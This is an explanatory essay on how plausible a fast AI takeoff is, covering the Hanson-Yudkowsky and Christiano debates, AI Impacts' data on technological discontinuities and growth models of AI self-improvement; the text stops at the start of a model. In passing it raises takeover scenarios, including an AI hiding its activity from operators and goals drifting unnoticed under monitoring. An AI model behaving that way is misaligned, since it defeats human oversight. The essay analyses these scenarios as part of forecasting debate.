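# Fast AI takeoff: how plausible it is, and why researchers still disagree after new evidence

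## What is a fast takeoff, and what exactly is in dispute?

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to far stronger AI within days, months or at most a year or two. Older texts call this a "hard takeoff" or "foom". In the usual account, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In a slow (or continuous) takeoff, the same rise takes years, and weaker systems visibly change the world first. The speed of takeoff affects how much warning people would get and whether they could learn from the failures of weaker systems before stronger ones arrived.

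### Good's loop

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

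Good left the repetition implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, makes it explicit. A first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a current version of the loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues use "explosion" to mean years of advances happening in months or less.

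The Forethought paper counts a system that builds a new successor as recursive self-improvement, so a machine doesn't have to rewrite its own code while running. It also counts cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. The loop can run through hardware or software, but software is quicker because a laboratory can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Most of the recent argument is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data drive the acceleration without more chips.

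Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises imply that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. If every machine needed ten years to design its successor, each premise would still hold, but nobody would call the result an explosion. If each improvement were much harder to find than the one before, the machines would keep getting better, but ever more slowly. To know whether an explosion would follow, we would have to measure how long each round takes and whether its gain outweighs the added difficulty of the next.

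Good's argument also has a gap at the start, because it assumes a machine that already beats everyone at everything, while real systems begin to help with research long before that, and unevenly. The writer Eryk Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), grants that models have become much stronger at tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as code, but denies that they must therefore be gaining the other abilities that the self-improvement loop needs.

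### Four questions under one name

People who argue about takeoff are often arguing about different questions: when strong AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, whether one project will pull far ahead of the others, and how soon the world outside the laboratory will change.

Takeoff speed is most easily confused with timelines, the term for when advanced AI will arrive. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra separates the two with a thought experiment. Cotra asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

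People with the fast view expect AI research to accelerate itself for some months while physical technology barely changes. Then an immensely capable AI produces, in months, weeks or even days, technologies that would have taken humans centuries. People with the slow view also expect a self-reinforcing loop, but they think it has to include the physical side of AI production, so the world becomes unrecognisable over a matter of years. A third group expects no takeoff, with AI only modestly speeding up research or making up for a stagnation that would otherwise have set in. All three groups have the same timeline for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work). Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now expect AGI to arrive very soon but transform the world very slowly.

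Sceptics are not the only ones who combine short timelines with a slow takeoff. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI's strategy assumed that the safest route was to reach strong AI soon and then have a slow takeoff.

A person could also consistently expect strong AI to arrive late and takeoff to be fast, with strong AI arriving in 2090 and takeoff ending by 2091. In practice, though, beliefs about timelines and takeoff speed are related. Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect full automation of science to come later. She adds that people with the very shortest timelines tend to use a less demanding definition of AGI. Measuring takeoff from a weaker system makes the path to superintelligence look longer, so part of the disagreement about speed is about when to start counting.

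The first big public debate centred on whether one project would pull ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local" increase in capability, and remarked that most critics objected to "fast" whereas Hanson objected to "local". In 2011 he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe his scenario, in which a small team finds some deep insights, combines them with published work, and builds an AI able to reprogram itself.

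Hanson accepted that growth can speed up suddenly. He thought that farming and industry each multiplied the world economy's growth rate a hundredfold or more, in a short time by the standards of the day. He pointed out that Edinburgh gained some advantage from being early to the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. He gave the basement scenario a small chance and thought it was good that somebody was working on it.

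Speed and concentration are therefore separate questions, though a fast takeoff makes any lead matter more. In Cotra's example, a six-month lead in AI might become a lead of centuries in weapons. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) combined the two by describing a fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group and a slow one as a continuous acceleration spread across many, and much later writing does the same. Paul Christiano, who was then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of the slow view among people who take the dangers of AI seriously.

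In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, meaning how quickly AI systems improve, from an impact takeoff, meaning how quickly their effect on some part of the world grows. Decisions about deployment delay impact far more than capability. Chan and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion a real possibility, but they allow that generally superhuman AI might do little to speed up technological progress, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and developers have to satisfy regulators.

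Such delays are central to the argument of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology". *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* covers Narayanan's dispute with Cotra over how quickly AI will progress and spread through society. Ege Erdil, who models AI and economic growth and wrote *Hyperbolic takeoff* (2022), expects enormous growth eventually, but more from automation across the whole economy than from a burst of research inside one laboratory.

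### How fast is fast?

The numbers attached to a fast takeoff have shifted. On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, as opposed to years or decades. In November Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's timescale as a few days, and in December as roughly a week. Hanson reckoned that the AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in that week. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right. He had in mind some number of years to bring an AI up to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and further improvement after that.

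The next day Yudkowsky loosened the claim further, saying that a foom that took two years would still be fast enough for his argument. He reasoned that computers work on a different timescale from humans. A two-gigahertz processor core performs about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, so the whole range that humans see as running from sudden to gradual is narrow on a computer's timescale. Hanson objected that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that projects have been kept secret for two years before.

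The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speeds differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, he called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A one-year takeoff, which is fast by today's usage, would be moderate by his, as would most takeoffs that people now call slow.

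Christiano proposed judging takeoff speed by world economic growth instead of by how long the takeoff lasts. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. Christiano was asking whether growth passes through intermediate rates, such as 30% a year, or jumps straight from 3% to 3,000%.

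A takeoff that is slow in this sense may not feel slow. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. If human output stays constant and AI starts at about one eightieth of it, AI produces as much as humans after four years, and total output has roughly doubled. A year later, AI produces three times as much as humans, and the total has doubled again. This takeoff counts as slow even though the economy has quadrupled in five years. The yearly growth rates are about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%, so an economist might not notice anything very odd in the first two years.

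The AI Impacts page, which compares estimates of world output over thousands of years, lists only two apparent cases that fail the test, meaning that output doubled without an earlier doubling in four times the period or less. One falls between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, from much thinner records, falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The page's corresponding author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects a fast takeoff and later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

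Yudkowsky predicted that the AI takeoff would fail Christiano's test, but he rejected the framing. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said he did not expect growth of 3,000% a year at any point. He mainly expected growth to stay around 5% until an AI killed everybody more or less at once, in which case output figures would give no warning.

They could also mislead in the other direction. If a laboratory went from human-level to vastly superhuman AI in three months, but regulation and the time needed to build factories then held world output to a four-year doubling, Christiano's test would class the takeoff as slow, even though capabilities had grown about as fast as anyone has proposed. The test is a good guide to what most people would live through but a poor one to what happens inside the laboratory, and a good deal of later confusion comes from using it for both.

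The word "slow" has added to the confusion. Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because very powerful systems would be transforming the world before any superintelligence existed. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because the date at which superintelligence comes within reach also depends on which view is right. In 2024 the LessWrong writer Raemon objected to the label in a post titled "'Slow' takeoff is a terrible term for 'maybe even faster takeoff, actually'". In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares a gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which you still would not want to ski down. Alexander reports that Davidson forecast about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a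 year after that.

### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

Many of the people in this dispute state their beliefs as probabilities and try to revise them using Bayes' rule. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. Odds express a probability as a ratio, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 80% is 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one view is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the revised odds.

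Someone who considers fast and slow takeoffs equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1. If they then learn of a result that is twice as probable under the fast view as under the slow one, their odds of a fast takeoff become 2 to 1, or about 67%. The same result moves someone who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, to odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%. They still disagree, even though both updated correctly and agree on how strongly the result favors a fast takeoff.

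Evidence can't change a prior of zero, because zero times anything is zero. According to Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, Good, a Bayesian statistician who also predicted thinking machines, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data that turned up.

How impressive a result looks does not affect how well it distinguishes a fast takeoff from a slow one. If an AI passes a very hard exam, that may be a strong reason to expect human-level AI sooner. But if people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one both predicted a pass at about that time, the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1, so the pass is little evidence for either view.

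Other people's opinions can also count as evidence. Yudkowsky gave an example in 2008 with a coin that has already landed. You tell a friend that you think it came up heads with 80% probability. The friend, who is perfectly rational and has separate information, takes your evidence fully into account and answers 25%. To bring odds of 4 to 1 down to 1 to 3, the friend must have seen evidence of 12 to 1 for tails, so you should also move to 25%. This becomes harder when the friend trusts you less than you trust yourself. You may believe that you have already reduced the weight of your argument from 40 to 1 to a modest 4 to 1, while your friend, allowing for your overconfidence, counts it as 2 to 1.

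## Why did Hanson, Christiano and others expect no sudden jump?

Like Good, Hanson and Christiano expected machines to eventually improve machines, but they doubted that one machine or project would suddenly far surpass everything before it. They based this doubt mostly on how technology has advanced so far.

### Hanson: many small innovations

In 2008 Hanson argued from three premises. First, progress in almost any field is the sum of many small innovations and an occasional big one. Second, a system's ability depends mostly on how much useful knowledge it holds, and less on a clever basic design. Third, firms and countries copy, buy and trade each other's advances, so a leader's growth also helps its rivals grow. If AI follows the same pattern, ability should rise across a whole industry, perhaps very quickly, and no single system should go from negligible to dominant while the others fail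 to improve.

Hanson's example for the second premise was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues spent decades writing down common-sense facts for a computer to reason with. Lenat had earlier built a program that could revise its own rules of thumb, but it gradually stopped making progress. Hanson concluded that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky gave design much more weight, citing mainly the small difference in design between humans and chimpanzees.

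By 2019 Hanson was framing the first premise as a question about how "lumpy" progress is. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he offers two kinds of evidence that it isn't very lumpy. Most research papers get few citations, but the most-cited ones still account for a fairly small share of the total. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives have also improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. Hanson adds that big ideas usually need many small matching ones before they work, which smooths progress further.

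The citations are weak evidence. Hanson notes that their distribution looks the same in every field, so it would presumably look the same in a field about to produce an enormous jump in capability. The locomotives are better evidence, because engineers were trying to improve speed and efficiency, but they are only one case.

Lumpiness matters because it determines how much warning people get. Suppose human-level AI is expected, on average, in two centuries. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving is about half a percent every year, starting now. If it depends on thousands of small steps, it will arrive fairly close to the average date, and people will be able to see how far along they are. Hanson thought the second case was closer to the truth. In the same interview he said human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too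 late, but he could still be right about lumpiness.

Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump, meaning a large single advance, but he didn't think it was unusual compared with the lumps of the previous seventy years of computing. He said his view would change if he saw examples of single innovations that made a big difference to a whole system's performance, and in particular evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

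The third premise, about copying and trade, most directly opposes Yudkowsky's "local" takeoff. An advocate of fast takeoff can reply that an AI's changes to its own workings, unlike published research ideas, might be useless to a rival system with a different design, and that the owner would have no reason to sell them. Software markets also often end up with a few winners, even though everyone can see what the leader is selling. These points show that copying can be slow enough for a lead to matter if the leader is improving quickly, but they don't show that one project would outgrow the rest of the world.

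In 2023 Hanson restated his position, giving the scenario he was criticising a probability of "much less than one percent". In that scenario, an AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method and keeps working across a wide range of tasks and many orders of magnitude. The AI also becomes an agent with its own plans, its goals change radically as it grows, and its owners fail to notice despite testing and monitoring it heavily. Hanson argued that very lumpy advances are rare, as are techniques that improve abilities broadly and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long, so an advance that is all three should be rarer still.

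How much rarer the combination is depends on whether the three are correlated. If each had a 10% chance, to take an illustrative figure, and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. But a method for improving an AI's general ability would probably be both lumpy and broad. If a lump has a 10% chance, and is then 80% likely to be broad and 30% likely to stay secret, the chance of all three is 2.4%, or 24 times as high. Hanson's figure also covers more than speed, because it includes the AI's goals changing and its owners failing to notice. Somebody could accept the figure and still think a fast takeoff fairly likely if they expected it to happen in several laboratories at once or with the owners watching.

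In Hanson's own history of growth, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are candidates for a broad lump. He agreed that each may have come from one underlying innovation, but said that these were the three biggest innovations ever and that large parts of the existing world grew together each time. He also expected from this pattern that the next transition would last about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to catch problems. Three cases are too few to reliably predict the length of a fourth. The earlier transitions may also have been less widely shared than he suggests, since industry began in one country and humans began as a small population in Africa.

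### Christiano: a mediocre version comes first

Christiano's 2018 argument doesn't need Hanson's views about knowledge or trade. It goes roughly like this:

1. For almost any task, it is easier to build a slightly worse system than the best one.
2. A slightly worse system is nearly as useful, so it is worth paying for.
3. When many people are competing to do the task, somebody will build and use the slightly worse system first.

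Applied to AI research, the argument is that before any AI is excellent at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it. People will already be using the mediocre one widely, and it will have sped up research. The excellent one will therefore arrive when AI progress is already fast and AI is visibly changing the world, and it will increase the pace further instead of causing a leap from nothing. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano proposes measuring AI directly on the task of making further AI progress without human input, and says he expects performance to rise continuously however he divides up the task.

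He also argued that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. A fast takeoff would require investors to pass up those profits.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that the first premise is usually true but the conclusion doesn't follow. He says people will always be able to point to some precursor afterwards, but a precursor with 95% of the technology often has nowhere near 95% of the impact, or even 10%. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers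 also built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but the prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

He adds that outside circumstances can create a threshold even when the technology has none. An AI that can hide 95% of what it's doing from its operators has good reason to behave, while one that can hide everything may not. Cutting the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour helps little when most of the delay is in trials and approval. And a slightly worse AI may not persuade a board to spend a hundred million dollars. If one exciting result leads a laboratory to use ten times as much computing power, the next system may be much better than the last, even though the idea behind it was only a small advance.

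Delays like these make it doubtful that mediocre AI will transform the whole economy before excellent AI arrives. They matter much less inside AI labs, where a mediocre system can start writing code and running experiments as soon as it works.

Much then depends on whether a small idea known to only one group can still make a big difference. Christiano argues, also in Yudkowsky and Christiano, that this becomes less likely as a field grows. He says that making something valuable generally takes a lot of different things, and that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot more. He sees this as an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. Yudkowsky's counterexamples include AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which shocked specialists even though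 the first AlphaFold had already shocked them. Yudkowsky suggests that its parts had precedents scattered around the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to put them together.

Copying might also cause a jump, because a laboratory that has trained one human-level AI can run many copies of it, and the world's supply of intelligence might then increase greatly almost overnight. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines in a day, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. On this view, copying can amplify a jump in quality between one system and the next but can't create one, so the question is still whether the last system before human-level AI will be nearly as good.

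Christiano, the best-known gradualist, never thought the argument against a sudden jump was conclusive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, which made his view much more moderate than Hanson's.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is our own species. The lineages of humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, and natural selection can only have changed a limited number of genes since then. Yet humans build nuclear reactors, and chimpanzees can't build even crude ones. Our ancestors were selected for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains turned out to work for metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics as well. Yudkowsky concludes that some small change in the design of a mind brings a huge increase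 in generality, and that AI researchers could stumble on it as evolution did.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts more weight on brain size. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but have the same main parts, with no special module for engineering. The page does not identify the crucial change, which might have been language, abstract concepts, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough before any of them was much use.

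Christiano responded that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Traits that nobody is optimising can change very quickly, in human technology as well as in nature. If evolution had been selecting for the ability to do science, it would have produced a chimpanzee-sized brain that was quite good at science long before it produced ours. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so they should find the intermediate versions.

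He also pointed out that this explanation limits how much the chimpanzee case can prove. Suppose you gave his story about evolution a 25% probability before considering chimpanzees. If the story is true, a human leap is no surprise, even if deliberately engineered intelligence improves smoothly. So the leap has a probability of at least 25% on the smooth view, and at most 100% on the view that AI will jump. The likelihood ratio in favour of jumps is therefore at most 4 to 1. That could raise someone's probability of a jump from 20% to 50%, but it wouldn't settle the matter.

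Yudkowsky argued that showing how evolution differs from engineering doesn't show that engineering will be smooth. He accused Christiano of explaining away contrary cases and then assuming smoothness by default. Humans, he argued, are still evidence that such a design exists. For Christiano's forecast to come true, AI developers would have to find something general enough to double the world economy in four years, but not find anything more general in that time. Yudkowsky did allow that training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors, follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did. In 2021 he thought systems such as GPT-3 had a wide but shallow kind of generality that no animal has had.

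It's also unclear whether the leap happened inside individual brains. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success to better group intelligence, through innovations such as language. Hanson interprets research on human uniqueness as showing that several modest changes in the brain together made language and culture possible. If that is right, much of the leap came from people accumulating what others had learned. Language models start with much of that knowledge, so they may already have had this jump. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI.

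Size alone hasn't had the same effect in AI. By the same page's figures, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-2 to roughly 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That growth factor is hundreds of times the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size, and it brought large improvements without a runaway. The page's explanation is that nobody knows where the threshold is. That may well be true, but then the absence of a jump at any particular size is very weak evidence against the theory, and the theory is little help in predicting when a jump would come.

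### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky's other main reply uses the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction to challenge the claim that mediocre self-improvement comes before excellent self-improvement. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new splittings that each splitting causes. The reaction dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Adding a little more uranium can raise the factor past 1 without any change in the underlying physics.

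After 10,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 leaves about one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while a factor of 1.001 produces about 22,000 for every one. A 0.2% difference in the factor therefore determines whether there is an explosion. If AI self-improvement works like this, a system just below the threshold could be mediocre, harmless and unprofitable, while a slightly better one could start runaway self-improvement.

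But crossing the threshold doesn't by itself make the growth fast. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 rounds to double. In a bomb, a round lasts around ten billionths of a second, so 693 rounds take about seven millionths of a second. If a round of AI improvement took an hour, doubling would take 29 days. If it took a week, doubling would take more than 13 years. The factor could also keep rising as the systems improve, and at 1.1 a doubling takes only about seven rounds. The analogy is a good answer to the claim that smooth inputs must give smooth outputs. But like Good's argument, it leaves the length of each round open, so it doesn't show whether a takeoff would last a week or a decade.

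People who expect gradual progress can also question where the threshold is. Researchers already use computers to design better computers and software to write better software, so research as a whole was self-reinforcing before AI contributed to it. An AI that writes mediocre code speeds up this existing loop. By the time an AI could keep the loop going without humans, research by people and machines together might have been accelerating for years, and progress might not change noticeably when the AI's own factor passed 1.

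Yudkowsky guessed that AI would take roughly a month, or possibly an hour, to go from mediocre to great at self-improvement. He based this on the roughly 10,000 years humans took to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to put together AI systems, which is a very short time for evolution. The conversion is very loose. It assumes that AI research relates to AI self-improvement as evolution relates to human culture, and he doesn't derive the month from any measurement of how AI research works.

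### What the history of technology shows

Both sides kept appealing to history, so Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, examined it. Grace had complained in AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* that people in the debate rarely changed each other's minds.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, measures each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose something stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it's now at 800, it has gained 200 units, or a hundred years of progress at the old rate, in five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years as substantial discontinuities and those of more than a hundred as large ones. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point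 was plainly outside it, and called the jump robust if it was.

They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. These came from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
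| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
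| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub> | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, and asked other people to suggest more, so their finding of a large robust jump in 12 of 38 trends gives only a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar technologies. The size of some jumps also depends on which curve one fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if they were following a curve that accelerates towards a vertical line, and the data for warships fit such a curve quite well.

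Even so, Grace writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that large discontinuities turned out to be more common than she had thought, though still not that common. An AI Impacts page that predates the full results had called their base rate "extremely low" and counted around five verified examples. On average, a trend had a large robust jump about once in a thousand years, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress. The second figure seems more relevant to AI, because a field that makes as much progress in ten years as others make in a century has, other things equal, more chances for a jump in each calendar year.

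The kinds of trend that jumped give some support to Christiano. Sixteen trends concerned features of products, such as the size of a ship, that are good to have but aren't the main point. These had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, while the other 22 trends had 0.7 each. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a large discontinuity. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per kilogram, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. This was probably because Germany wanted to frighten Parisians and was willing to accept a small shell and poor aim. Perhaps someone could have built such a gun much earlier but had no reason to. But six trends is a small number, and Grace leaves open whether jumps are rarer where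 people are trying harder.

Other cases look more like what Yudkowsky had in mind. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners a few years later. Aeroplanes then got faster much more quickly than ships did, but this did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because no aeroplane could fly that far without stopping. In 1919 one made the crossing, and the record immediately rose about fourfold. Range and speed had both been improving steadily, but the record jumped only when range passed the width of the ocean.

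This closely resembles the view that Soares and Yudkowsky set out in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. They say the central disagreement is whether improvement comes mainly from existing systems moving along their curves or from new systems on much steeper ones. The aeroplane was a new system on a steeper curve, but anyone plotting the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted roughly when the jump would come and how big it would be. Grace makes the same point about the intercontinental missile, which had to travel at enormous speed to reach another continent. Jumps like these surprise people who track the existing record but not the new system. They are a reason to measure AI's research ability separately, before it is good enough to noticeably affect the overall pace of progress.

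Grace also noticed a less comforting pattern. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. After the new superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature began rising by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. So a jump may often be the start of faster progress rather than a one-off gain. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

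The study included only two AI trends, and neither jumped by ten years or more. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that did so well in the 2012 image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of the trend, but there were just two earlier years of results to compare it with. Chess and image recognition are both narrow tasks, and none of the programs helped to build its successor.

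That last difference is the strongest reason to doubt the whole comparison, because a steamship doesn't design the next steamship. Defenders of the historical approach answer that people nearly always have some reason to think their case is special, and most such cases turn out to be ordinary. But the record is also about discontinuity, which is somewhat different from takeoff speed. As *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains, progress is discontinuous if there's a switch to a new mode of growth, while a takeoff can be fast without any switch if one continuous mode accelerates steeply enough. AI Impacts accepts that an intelligence explosion wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only slightly quicker than the one before. So the study is fair evidence against expecting one secret insight to change everything, but much weaker evidence against a feedback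 loop.

### Thorstad on the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. For this to happen, growth has to accelerate and then continue through a great many rounds of improvement. Thorstad argues that this is a strong assumption, that such growth is rare, and that people who assume it need correspondingly strong evidence.

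He gives several reasons to doubt that they have it. Ideas tend to get harder to find. A process with many parts is limited by the part that improves least. Machines need energy and materials. Abilities also often grow much more slowly than the resources behind them. For example, the computing power available for chess, weather forecasting and similar tasks has grown exponentially, while performance has risen roughly linearly.

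Thorstad then considers arguments on the other side, including one from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers suggested that a 10% gain in intelligence should bring at least a 10% gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He noted that small differences between people, such as between Alan Turing and an average person, make a large difference to what they can design. Thorstad replies that such observations cover a small range and at most a step or two of improvement, so they can't show that the gains would stay proportional for long enough to take us far beyond human ability.

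The point about chess is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on the units. On the standard chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 in the stronger player's favour, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. So if a program gains points at a constant rate, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. There's no obvious reason to prefer points to odds, and neither measures how much a better AI speeds up the making of the next one, which is what matters for takeoff. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks for evidence of sustained growth. AI Impacts similarly argued that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate the world, so somebody needs to show why the one in AI development would. It said that a quantitative model of the loop could change its mind.

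Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simple model of one bottleneck, the time that experiments take. A researcher chooses from a pool of hypotheses, a fraction *r* of which are useful. With probability β the researcher picks the best one, and otherwise picks at random, so the chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)*r*. In this model, a brilliant researcher with β = 0.9 makes progress at most nine times as fast as an ordinary one with β = 0.1, however hard the problem is. The ratio is close to nine when nearly every hypothesis is useless and falls to one when they all work.

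This ceiling comes largely from how Luuk sets up the model. Intelligence affects only the choice of the next experiment, and every experiment takes the same time whoever designs it. In practice, a better researcher might also find a faster test or learn more from each result. The maximum also depends on the starting point, since a researcher with β = 0.001 could speed up by up to a thousandfold. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the length of each experiment matters. A researcher who always chose perfectly needed about 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 when each took one, as in software. Most AI research is done in software, and Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weakest there.

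## Can AI research feed on itself fast enough to run away?

AI research can go through many rounds of improvement quickly because most of it happens in software. But a runaway requires each round to be quicker than the last. Better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers, which speeds up the next round, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find, which slows the next round. Economists compare these two effects with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth, and several groups have since fitted it to data on AI.

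### The growth model

S is the level of a laboratory's software, meaning how much the laboratory can get out of a given amount of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures S by how much less training is needed to match an older model. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, so S rose 700-fold on this measure. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

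The model assumes that

growth rate of S = a × E<sup>λ</sup> × S<sup>−β</sup>

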